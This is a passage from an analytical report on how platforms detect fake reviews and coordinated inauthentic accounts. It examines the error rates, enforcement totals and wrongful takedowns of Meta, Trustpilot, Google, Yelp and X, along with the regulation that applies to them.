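| Sexual content | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approve | 72% | 95% |

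The enforcement threshold follows the paper's stated rule of putting precision before recall, so the system left almost a third of the violating sexual content to other checks. The automatic approvals are less reassuring, because precision on shock and gore was 72 per cent, so more than a quarter of those approvals in the test were wrong.

Mathur and colleagues also report that fewer than 1 per cent of decisions were overturned. That is hard to reconcile with an enforcement precision of 92 to 95 per cent, which implies that 5 to 8 per cent of the classifier's enforcement decisions were mistakes. Requiring channels to belong to a cluster may have removed many of these errors. But most people who lose a channel by mistake may never get the decision reversed, in which case the overturn rate is a poor measure of accuracy.

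The abstract of *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system was deployed on a major video platform and terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. The full paper, however, refers to test data and gives no totals. The reported clusters average only 2.6 channels, and two or three channels could easily belong to one family or small company, so the cluster requirement protects honest users less than the word "cluster" suggests. The abstract also credits automation with saving about 83 hours of human review. If that covers all six months, it comes to just over two seconds per terminated channel, so people probably looked at few of them.

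The order of the steps would suit a system against astroturfing, but the second step would not, because it checks whether the content is synthetic, not whether the channels pose as independent.

### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's first worldwide estimate of how often it removes content by mistake. Precision was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. Both figures are true, and they differ for the same reason that the false positive rate and the precision differ in the first table.

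Meta puts wrongful removals in that quarter at about 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's article *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". By the middle of 2026, precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

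To make these estimates, Meta samples content it has acted against and has people label it again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check an item, and a third decides if they disagree. This should work reasonably well for nudity or threats, where the violation is visible in the post. It is much less suited to astroturfing, because a post in a fake crowd usually breaks no rule by itself, and a reviewer would have to know who controlled the account. The estimates also pool all of Meta's policies and count pieces of content, so they don't show how often the company wrongly suspends an account for inauthentic behaviour.

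### Wrongful takedowns in the autumn of 2026

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026, in Fortune) describes three political campaigns that ran into restrictions on Meta's platforms in October 2026. None of these cases is known to have involved an astroturfing detector, but they show what happens when automated enforcement restricts a genuine political group at a busy moment.

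On October 17, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against the Trump administration, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. According to the coalition's letter to Mark Zuckerberg (No Kings Coalition, 2026), the account vanished at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and reappeared at 3:03 p.m., but its administrators could not get in until 5:41 p.m.

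Meta first blamed the suspension on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta said instead that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot activity. Meta apologised, but the coalition replied that the explanation didn't add up.

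If Meta's second explanation is right, the signal correctly detected software, and the mistake was treating software as a sign of abuse. A growing number of honest organisations will presumably trigger such signals as they give routine work to AI agents.

Ten days later, Instagram took down a page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice cited Meta's standards on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until April 2027 to appeal. The page was back by the next morning. Wallace reports that Meta again blamed its automation.

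In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring the opposition candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, through its algorithms and AI restrictions. On October 15 the electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied any bias and attributed the incidents to technical faults, anti-fraud measures and legal compliance (Savarese, 2026, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*). The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate, which undermined the technical explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Lula won the runoff, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

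The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, said the company's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. It also asked why the account was not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent accounts extra human review (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026).

Meta promised Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic limit on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). The No Kings account was hidden for about 90 minutes, so a two-hour deadline would have allowed the whole outage. The coalition has asked for review within one hour. Having a person review the case before accounts like these are suspended would be a better safeguard, because restoring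 an account after a rally does not recover the audience it lost.

Meta is automating more of its reviews, and by June language models had taken over about half of all review requests, Wallace reports, citing the Financial Times. Meta says the models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 per cent more violations. These averages don't measure the harm from a wrongful takedown, which depends heavily on whose account it is and when it happens.

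Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, adds that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system. As with combining signals, adding an appeal corrects errors only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first, and a similar model using the same data may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Writers whom text detectors wrongly flag

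Mistakes can also repeatedly affect the same kind of person. People who write in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases. This makes their text more predictable, so a perplexity test is more likely to flag it as machine-written.

The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. They made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12 per cent.

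In reply, Jiang, Hao and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for graduate school, built detectors from a large, carefully chosen sample of GRE essays. *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024) reports that these detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. ETS has an interest in detectors that work on its own tests, but its results are compatible with those of the 2023 study. That study tested ready-made products, several of which relied on perplexity, while ETS trained its detectors on essays by the kind of people they would judge. The bias seems to come from how developers build a detector and is not inevitable.

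Newer commercial detectors make far fewer false accusations overall. Pangram made none on Desai and colleagues' English texts, so it probably has little bias on long documents. Its bias on short reviews is less certain, because it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the human-written ones from Amazon. A detector could have that average while wrongly flagging 11 per cent of reviewers in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and 1 per cent of everyone else. Only a separate count for each group would reveal the difference, as it did for TeleTwin's political communities.

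Even an unbiased detector could produce unequal removals. People who write in a second language have more reason to ask a chatbot to translate or tidy a review, so a site that removed AI-polished reviews would remove a larger share of theirs than of other customers'.

### Where platforms draw the line on honest coordination

Many honest groups do what coordination detectors look for. An advocacy group gives supporters a form letter, a singer's fans agree on a hashtag and a time to post it, a union asks its members to reply to an employer's post, and campaign volunteers share the day's message. Their posts can match in wording and timing as closely as those of an astroturfing operator.

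Meta's policy prohibits deception about who is behind an account, so a thousand union members who post the same sentence under their own names do not break it. Cases are harder when an operator infiltrates a genuine community or takes over its page, because removing everything connected to the operator would also punish the members. In late 2025 Meta revised the policy partly to help authentic communities stay online after a covert operation targets or co-opts them.

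Removal can also depend on whether participants were paid. The Los Angeles Times reported that in February 2020 Twitter suspended 70 accounts that were posting identical messages in support of Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign. The campaign was paying organisers to promote the candidate to their friends and followers. These were real people, and some may have believed what they posted, but Twitter's rules at the time prohibited paying others for artificial amplification, even if each person used only one account. The rules did allow people to coordinate in support of a cause.

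The platform's private signals can help clear an honest group as well as expose a fake one. Four hundred union members will usually have four hundred phones, accounts of many different ages and histories of posting about other things. These signals are weaker evidence of honesty for a phone bank where thirty volunteers share an office connection, and weaker still for supporters who opened accounts last week because a campaign asked them to. Challenging each account is a much fairer first step for these groups than removal, because a real person can answer the challenge, while the operator of a fake group has to answer it for every account.

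## What review sites' enforcement figures show

Review sites decide millions of times a year whether to remove a review, and the largest sites publish the totals. Companies treat these totals as evidence that their detectors work. When Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot in March 2026, for example, the company responded partly by citing the number of fake reviews it had removed.

### The latest totals

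Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11 per cent of the reviews submitted that year, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Software made 91 per cent of the removals. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports 70 million submissions in 2025 and 4.5 million removals in 2024. For 2024, Trustpilot counted 61 million reviews and attributed 90 per cent of removals to software.

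The Google Maps figures come from Samantaray (2026), *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, and the others come from announcements by Amazon, Tripadvisor (2025) and Yelp.

| Site | Year | Reviews submitted | Blocked or removed | Share of submissions | What software did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | 91% of removals |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7% | 90% of removals |
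| Amazon | 2025 | not given | "hundreds of millions" | – | not given |
| Google Maps | 2025 | about 1.3 billion | 292 million | about 23% | not given |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million | 9% | rejected 7.3% of submissions |
| Yelp | 2025 | 22 million | 2.4 million | 11% | hid a further 17% of submissions |

Google gives only the number of reviews it blocked or removed and the number it published (more than a billion), so its total and share in the table are approximate. Tripadvisor reports every two years, most recently for 2024.

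The rows are hard to compare because each company counts something different. Google counts reviews that broke any of its policies, 292 million in all, and a real customer's review can break a policy without being fake. Amazon counts suspected fakes that it blocked before anyone could read them. Yelp's software hides reviews for lack of detail as well as for signs of dishonesty, so its 17 per cent includes some that are merely unhelpful.

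Even figures for the same site can differ. In March 2026 Trustpilot (2026) said that the 7.8 million reviews it removed in 2025 "included 9% of total reviews submitted in the year", or about 6.3 million. The other 1.5 million were probably submitted in earlier years. The later figure of 11 per cent seems to be all 7.8 million removals divided by the number of reviews submitted in 2025.

Amazon's figures have become less precise. It reported blocking more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023 (Amazon, 2024) and, in a later article on its work with other review sites, more than 275 million in 2024. In 2025 the figure was "hundreds of millions", which would be accurate whether the number had fallen by a quarter or tripled.

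The share of reviews a site removes can change for reasons that have little to do with fake opinions. Yelp removed 3 per cent of the reviews submitted in 2024 and 11 per cent of those submitted in 2025. When Yelp closes an account for deception or abuse, it also removes the account's reviews, and in 2025 it closed over 1.3 million accounts, 138 per cent more than the year before. Yelp attributes the increase mainly to scammers posing as airline telephone support, who held more than 889,800 of the closed accounts. It closed nearly 2,000 accounts for taking part in review-exchange rings or similar activity. The scam accounts probably explain much of the rise in removed reviews, though Yelp doesn't say how many reviews came from them.

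### Why the same total can mean opposite things

A site's removal total counts only the reviews it caught. Trustpilot's removals rose by 73 per cent in 2025, while submissions rose by about 15 per cent. Fakes may have become more common, the filter may have become stricter, or both. AJ Bell's *Trustpilot extends buyback after growth accelerates in second half* reports that Trustpilot had introduced new AI-enabled fraud detection, so a stricter filter explains at least part of the rise. The 2024 figures have the same problem. TechInformed reports that automatic removals grew by 53 per cent that year and that Trustpilot credited its improved systems.

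Suppose a site receives 10 million reviews a year and announces that it removed 600,000 fakes last year and 1 million this year. The table gives two histories that would produce these figures.

| | Better filter, last year | Better filter, this year | More fakes, last year | More fakes, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes submitted | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,900,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Fakes removed | 580,000 | 950,000 | 570,000 | 960,000 |
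| Genuine reviews removed by mistake | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| **Published total** | **600,000** | **1,000,000** | **600,000** | **1,000,000** |
| Fakes still on the site | 520,000 | 150,000 | 1,330,000 | 2,240,000 |
| Share of remaining reviews that are fake | 5.5% | 1.7% | 14% | 25% |

In the first scenario, the number of fakes stays the same and the filter's recall rises from 53 to 86 per cent, so the site becomes much more trustworthy. In the second, recall stays at 30 per cent while operators send far more fakes, and a quarter of the reviews customers read are fake. The removal total also includes genuine reviews that the site mistook for fakes.

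The share of detected fakes that software caught is no more informative. It rises if the site dismisses half its investigators, even if the software doesn't improve. It also excludes the fakes that both the software and the investigators missed.

If software made 90 per cent of Trustpilot's removals in 2024 and 91 per cent in 2025, the remaining removals grew from about 450,000 to about 700,000. A better automated filter would not explain that increase by itself, so fakes may also have become more common, or staff may have found them faster. But active warnings on business profiles rose only 20 per cent, to 10,338 in 2025. Trustpilot reserves these warnings for persistent violations, so the number of persistent offenders apparently grew much more slowly than the number of removals.

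Google restricted posting by more than 782,000 accounts in 2025. If those accounts had written all 292 million reviews that it blocked or removed, each would have written about 370. Many of the accounts responsible therefore either kept the right to post or disappeared in some other way that Google doesn't report.

A site could distinguish between the two histories in the table by investigating a random sample of its published reviews and estimating how many are fake. It would need order numbers, device records or answers from the reviewers to do this. A random sample of removed reviews, like the one Meta takes of its own removals, would let the site estimate how many were removed by mistake. None of the companies' announcements includes either estimate.

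### Few counts of AI-written reviews

Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 because it judged them AI-generated, about 0.7 per cent of submissions. Yelp's systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, about 2 per cent. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI to scale up their deception, NewsIreland.EU reports, but Trustpilot, Amazon and Google give no number for this.

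These numbers mainly measure enforcement of a ban on AI writing. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who use AI to polish their writing. Tripadvisor removes them anyway, because it doesn't want what Foley calls a "sea of sameness". The counts also include only text that the sites' detectors recognised. A review written by a fine-tuned model would probably go undetected and be counted as genuine.

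Estimates from outside the review sites have a similar weakness. The Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews, told ABC News that AI-generated reviews began to appear in large numbers in mid-2023 and had multiplied since. It analysed 73 million reviews, but its conclusion depends on how accurately its software recognises AI-generated text.

Tripadvisor's largest reported category of fraud has little to do with AI. Owners, employees and other people connected to a business wrote 54 per cent of the fake reviews it caught, to boost the business's ranking. Tripadvisor also linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses reward staff for positive reviews. Some of those reviewers had probably stayed at the hotel, so the fraud count includes improperly solicited reviews of real experiences.

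### The reviews that Which? bought

An outsider can learn what gets past a filter by buying fake reviews and seeing what happens to them. In May and June 2022 the British consumer organisation Which? invented a company, Gold Lion Labs, that claimed to offer PCR tests, and paid a broker named Xealme to post five-star reviews of it on Facebook, Google and Trustpilot. Some brokers charged as little as £4 a review.

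| Platform | Time for 19 reviews to appear | What the platform did after Which? reported its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | five days | Removed 18 of 29 fake reviewer profiles at first, and the rest more than a month later; left the invented company's page online |
| Google | within a week | Said that it was still investigating, removing content and blocking accounts |
| Trustpilot | within three weeks | Removed suspected fakes from linked businesses, restricted two of them and sent Xealme a cease-and-desist letter |

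The reviews were unsophisticated. Which? suggested a French review to the broker that translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" Two Trustpilot reviewers posted it within two days, so even a search for identical text could have found the pair. Gold Lion Labs still reached a Trustpilot score of 4.6, compared with a category average of 3.6.

The Facebook reviewers also formed the kind of dense cluster that graph methods look for. Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that Which? found the 19 profiles had also reviewed 168 businesses. All 19 had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. Facebook could have found this pattern too, since Which? found it using public pages.

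Meta said that it had devoted extensive time and resources to the problem, and later that it had asked the reported accounts for further authentication. Google said that most of its reviews were authentic and that it used human operators and technology to watch for fraud around the clock. Trustpilot said that its software had already flagged several of the businesses. That seems to be true, but flagging a business doesn't necessarily correct its score. One business that a Gold Lion reviewer had also praised carried a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour and still scored 4.9. Trustpilot later gave it a more severe warning, after which its score was 4.3.

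The three platforms removed more than a thousand reviews as a result of the investigation. Companies presumably include such removals in their annual totals, along with the reviews their own detectors found.

The test shows that fakes could get through easily, but not what share did, because Which? did not report how many attempts Xealme made. If Xealme made 19 attempts on a site and all succeeded, the site was probably catching fewer than 15 per cent of such reviews. (At 15 per cent, the chance of 19 successes in a row is 0.85¹⁹, or about 5 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.) If Xealme needed 60 attempts to place 19 reviews, the site was catching about two-thirds.

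The test is also more than four years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current filters or current AI text. A better test would log every attempt, use several brokers, and mix human-written reviews with reviews from language models, including fine-tuned ones. It would also measure recall, which the companies' totals don't include.

Another way to look for fake reviews from outside is to watch the market where people order them. In 2025 Yelp found more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals that were trying to trade or pay for reviews, 45 per cent more than in 2024. It reported over 1,020 cases to other platforms, and 60 per cent of the reports led to action. As with a rise in removals, the increase could mean that there were more such attempts or that Yelp searched harder.

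### Counting deletions on Google Maps

Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, describes a count of deleted reviews that did not rely on Google's own statistics. Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software, and Cartelis, a data consultancy in Paris, collected every review on 9,048 business profiles in the United States and 40 European countries (but not Britain) each morning from 11 to 24 August 2026. They counted a review as deleted if it appeared in one complete listing and was missing from the next.

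About 500 (1.95 per cent) of the 25,895 reviews published between 7 and 17 August were gone within seven days. Older reviews disappeared much less often. Excluding six brands that lost reviews in bulk, about one in 1,500 of all reviews on the profiles disappeared during the fortnight.

Reviewflowz has a commercial interest in making business owners worry about lost reviews, but its study is better designed than that might suggest. The company picked brands at random from an open map dataset instead of using its own customers, and it discarded incomplete listings so that a missing page would not look like a deletion. The sample excludes brands whose first location had fewer than 100 or more than 10,000 reviews, so new businesses, which gain most from a handful of fakes, are probably underrepresented.

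Google's own figures imply that it stopped a much larger share, more than a fifth of all reviews, but Reviewflowz could count only reviews that appeared. If 1.95 per cent of Google's billion published reviews disappeared in their first week, that would be about 20 million, or 7 per cent of the 292 million Google stopped. Most of Google's filtering therefore seems to happen before publication, where outsiders can't check it. Reviewflowz collected reviews once each morning, so it would also miss any that appeared and vanished between visits.

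It is also unclear why the reviews were deleted. Those most likely to disappear were one-star reviews, reviews from people posting for the first time and reviews on profiles with near-perfect ratings. The one-star reviews may have included many fake complaints from rivals, or business owners may have been quick to report honest ones. *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal and Pacheco, 2025) similarly found that Yelp's software disproportionately hid reviews by less-established users. That could be good detection or unfairness to newcomers, and telling which would require knowing which reviews were fake.

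Six brands, four American pest-control chains and two Spanish gyms, accounted for 1,568 of the 4,590 deletions. Such large batches suggest that Google removed whole groups of reviews at once. They also make counts over short periods unreliable, because a fortnight with one large purge can look very different from one without.

In April 2026 Google told businesses not to have their staff ask for reviews that mention them by name. In the count, reviews that named a person disappeared at almost the same rate as other reviews of the same business (1.01 times). Google may not be enforcing the rule by deletion, or it may be blocking the offending reviews before they appear. Many customers also name a helpful waiter without being asked, and the text alone doesn't show which reviews staff requested.

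### What American law asks of a site

Regulators and courts provide a second record, which, unlike the companies' totals, concerns named businesses that can contest the evidence. The FTC's rule mostly concerns those who write, buy and sell fake reviews. BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) explains that the rule also bans offering rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative. Company insiders who write reviews must disclose their connection under the rule.

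The law firm Keller and Heckman says the FTC can obtain civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counted as one violation, the kettle maker with fifty invented customers could face up to about $2.65 million in penalties.

Enforcement has been slow. On 22 December 2025, more than a year after the rule took effect, the FTC sent ten companies letters about possible violations (DLA Piper, 2025). After a notification from the FTC, the Department of Justice joined Illinois's attorney general on 11 May 2026 in suing a company called Premium Home Service, along with its owner. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the complaint alleges violations of the rule and two other laws and seeks civil penalties.

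The rule exempts businesses that merely host consumer reviews. The government has to prove what a seller or broker did, but a site such as Yelp or Google Maps generally doesn't have to prove anything about its filter.

Companies also bring cases against fake-review brokers. Amazon took legal action against 115 of them in two years, and in 2024 a court in Milan shut down one, Realreviews.it, and banned its operator from similar business. Such a judgment establishes that a particular service sold fakes with much more certainty than a detector can, but it covers only brokers that someone could identify and sue.

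### The British duty on publishers

Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required businesses that publish consumer reviews, including review sites, to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. Fake reviews include those that conceal that they were paid for. The duty also covers shops that display customer reviews on their own websites. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses that breach it up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

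A site therefore has to show what it did to keep fakes out, but not that few remain, and the duty sets no maximum error rate. A large removal total would help a site show effort, but in the invented example, the sites with 150,000 and 2.24 million remaining fakes could both report such a total.

The CMA also obtained formal commitments from Google in January 2025 and from Amazon in June 2025. Both agreed to strengthen how they detect and remove fake reviews and to penalise the businesses and reviewers responsible. These commitments also concern procedure, so the companies can keep them without measuring how many fakes they miss.

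### Italy's fine on Trustpilot

On 23 March 2026 the Italian Competition Authority fined Trustpilot €4 million for an unfair commercial practice. The authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026) says that Trustpilot did not adequately check whether reviews were authentic, including those it labelled as verified. The authority also found that businesses could choose which customers to invite to review them, which made the ratings less representative, and that Trustpilot did not give consumers proper access to information about paid services.

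BDK Advokati's *Misleading practices on digital platforms* reports that, according to the decision, a business could use the "verified" label after any interaction with a consumer, even a welcome email. More expensive subscriptions let businesses send more invitations, and invited reviews tended to be more positive and raised the businesses' scores and rankings. If this is right, it also weakens Lerman and colleagues' assumption that verified Trustpilot reviews are much harder to fake.

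The Italian decision was based on the gap between what the site told consumers and what it checked. Under that standard, a site that presents its reviews as authentic must be able to show that its checks justify that description. A site that made weaker promises would presumably have less to prove.

Trustpilot disputes the decision and said it would appeal. It says that in Italy the average score was 4.39 for paying businesses and 4.40 for non-paying businesses that actively use the site. It also says that worldwide it removed 15 per cent of the one-star reviews on paid profiles and the same share on free ones. In 2025 it took action against 454 paying businesses for fake reviews or for inviting only happy customers, and ended 121 of their subscriptions.

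These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that businesses can buy a better score, but they don't establish whether the reviews are authentic. Active free businesses can also send invitations, within tighter limits, so the average scores of paying and free businesses may both be too high for the same reason. Comparing invited and spontaneous reviews of the same business would better test whether invitations inflate scores. Equal removal rates show that Trustpilot treated the two groups alike, but it could have made the same mistakes in both.

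## What social networks' and AI companies' enforcement figures show

Review sites publish large totals and few cases, while Meta describes a handful of astroturfing networks on Facebook and Instagram at length, with the size, apparent origin and following of each. These descriptions give readers more to examine than a count of 7.8 million removals, but they also cover only the campaigns that somebody caught.

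### Meta's count of networks

Meta began publishing reports of its takedowns in 2017. According to Meta's own list, it first announced takedowns one at a time, added monthly summaries from early 2020 to early 2022, and then moved to quarterly reports, the last of them in May 2025. In its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published that December, Meta switched to two reports a year, saying this would allow deeper analysis. The public now waits longer to learn about takedowns. If Meta removed a network in April 2025, for example, it might not have reported the removal until December.

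The table covers every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour for which Meta gave the number of accounts. The two later editions are Meta's March and August 2026 *Adversarial Threat Reports*.

| Edition | Period covered | Networks | Networks per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | April to September 2025 | 7 | 3.5 |
| March 2026 | October to December 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| August 2026 | mainly January to June 2026 | 12 | 6 |

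Meta says it aims to report these networks comprehensively, so the increase probably doesn't just reflect which cases it chose to publish. But the numbers are so small that a few more investigators could account for the difference. The count is also a little uncertain, since Meta says in the March edition that it will cover eight networks but describes only six.

The networks are also mostly small. The twelve in the August edition had a total of 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and 1,259 of those belonged to one commercial operation in Israel. TikTok, which also counts by operation, said in May 2024 that it had disrupted 15 operations with a total of 3,001 accounts in the first four months of that year.

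In the same August edition, Meta's fraud investigators describe about 575,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta thinks the owners were probably storing the accounts until they were old enough to look trustworthy. Dormant accounts publish nothing, so no text detector could have found them.

### What gave the networks away

In May 2024, David Agranovich, Meta's threat disruption policy director, told reporters that the company's defences "already apply and appear to be effective" against AI-generated material, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Those defences look at behaviour more than content. At the time, Meta was seeing fairly simple uses of AI, such as profile pictures, posters and comments that real users recognised as propaganda.

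By August 2026, Meta had found AI-generated material in every network it described, and some operators were producing text, photographs and video for the same invented person. Meta still judged that behavioural detection worked. Readers can partly check that judgement against its nine shorter case studies.

| Network | What AI produced | Other traces that Meta describes | How Meta found it |
|---|---|---|---|
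| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | not specified | profiles apparently from account farms; advertisements shared with known Russian operations | not stated |
| Israel, aimed at eight countries | comments in bulk | clusters of automated accounts promoting the main ones | internal investigation |
| Iran, aimed at Africa | polished graphics | fake accounts commenting on the network's own posts | not stated |
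| Russia, aimed at Hungary | articles for invented news sites | dormant pages, all renamed at the same time | internal investigation |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | photographs, videos and biographies of invented experts | an invented think tank | tip from OpenAI |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the US | news articles | identical posts from different accounts in quick succession | not stated |
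| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa | not specified | overlap with a network removed earlier | not stated |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | images and videos | clusters of accounts promoting the network's own pages | not stated |
| Iran, aimed at the US | some of the posts | only American and Canadian proxy addresses | internal investigation |

Meta names a specific first lead for only one of the nine networks, and that lead came from another company. Where Meta credits an "internal investigation", readers learn who found the network but not which signal started the search. Speaking of the networks as a group, Meta says that behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis identified them. The traces in the third column are consistent with this, but investigators may have noticed many of them only after they started looking at the accounts.

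Meta does not say in any of the nine cases that the style of AI-written text exposed the operator. Copied wording appears in one case, in which the operator in Bulgaria had a language model write unique articles, then promoted them with accounts that posted identical messages.

The Israeli network comes closest to astroturfing in the sense of faking a crowd. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia, apparently for several paying clients. Supporting accounts commented on their posts, using software that had an AI service write comments to suit each post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". A search for copied text would probably have found little in these comments. But accounts that exist to make one page look popular have to keep interacting with it, and the network's 1,044 Instagram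 accounts left a large pattern for investigators to find. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of them, though Meta doesn't say how many of the followers were real.

In one case from the March edition, Meta's automated systems detected an Iranian network while the operators were still building it. A few elaborate personas, among them an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, wrote posts, and simpler accounts liked and shared them. Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts and reported negligible engagement from real communities, although about 41,000 accounts followed the network. When the operators tried to return, they dropped the elaborate personas and used new accounts that mostly commented.

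Meta attributed the second network to the public relations wing of the Pakistani military. The network used language models to write posts and comments in English and Urdu. It also generated video of journalists who did not exist. Its pages had about 64,000 followers. Meta began to investigate only after another company shared information, so its own systems had apparently not flagged the network.

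Operators can also hire real people, as review brokers do. The December edition describes freelancers in Mali, Nigeria, South Africa and elsewhere who ran pages posing as local media, probably on behalf of people in Russia. Meta found no evidence that most of them knew of the Russian connection. Their pages had 621,400 followers, the largest audience in any of the three editions. Many of the accounts were genuine, so signs of a fake account were of limited use in detecting the operation. The freelancers gave themselves away by running the same or nearly the same advertisements within about two days of each other, with matching disguised spellings such as "4ng0la". Meta's investigation also drew on a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference.

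The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Agranovich's. Behaviour can still expose campaigns when AI writes the posts, as it did in the Israeli case. But the number of networks Meta caught does not indicate how many it missed, and in at least two cases its own systems needed outside help. Meta has also become more cautious. It says that defenders' advantage is "real, but likely not indefinite", and that it has not yet seen attackers use autonomous AI agents extensively.

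Removal doesn't necessarily end a campaign. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that Meta has tracked since 2022, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It came back in March with the same kind of advertisements, now aimed at voters in Hungary.

### X's network of 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. About 200 of them had posted in a way that could manipulate "a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the accounts posted claims that AI was straining the electricity grid and raising prices, along with cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

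X did not name the accounts or the people running them. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* points out that X also gave no figures for reach and no details of the link to China. X did not describe what the other 199,800 accounts, 99.9 per cent of the total, had been doing. Axios could not establish whether X would suspend the accounts, and X did not answer its questions.

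Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked part of the claim. The hub has access to a platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. Linvill searched it for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement, and thought that X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. If so, X had largely stopped the campaign seven months before announcing it in August.

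Linvill's search supports X's claim that a coordinated group existed, but suggests the group was much less important than X's account implies. The search would have missed posts without that hashtag, and the 59 accounts are under a third of the 200. His conclusion that "no real humans" saw the posts also goes a little beyond the evidence, because people can read a post without liking or sharing it. Nobody outside X can say much about the larger network.

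DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years and contrasts it with what Twitter used to release. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave a group of approved researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent had received no likes. DiResta worked on that analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory and has an interest in defending this kind of research, but the figures show what outsiders can learn from a full set of posts. X released nothing comparable in 2026.

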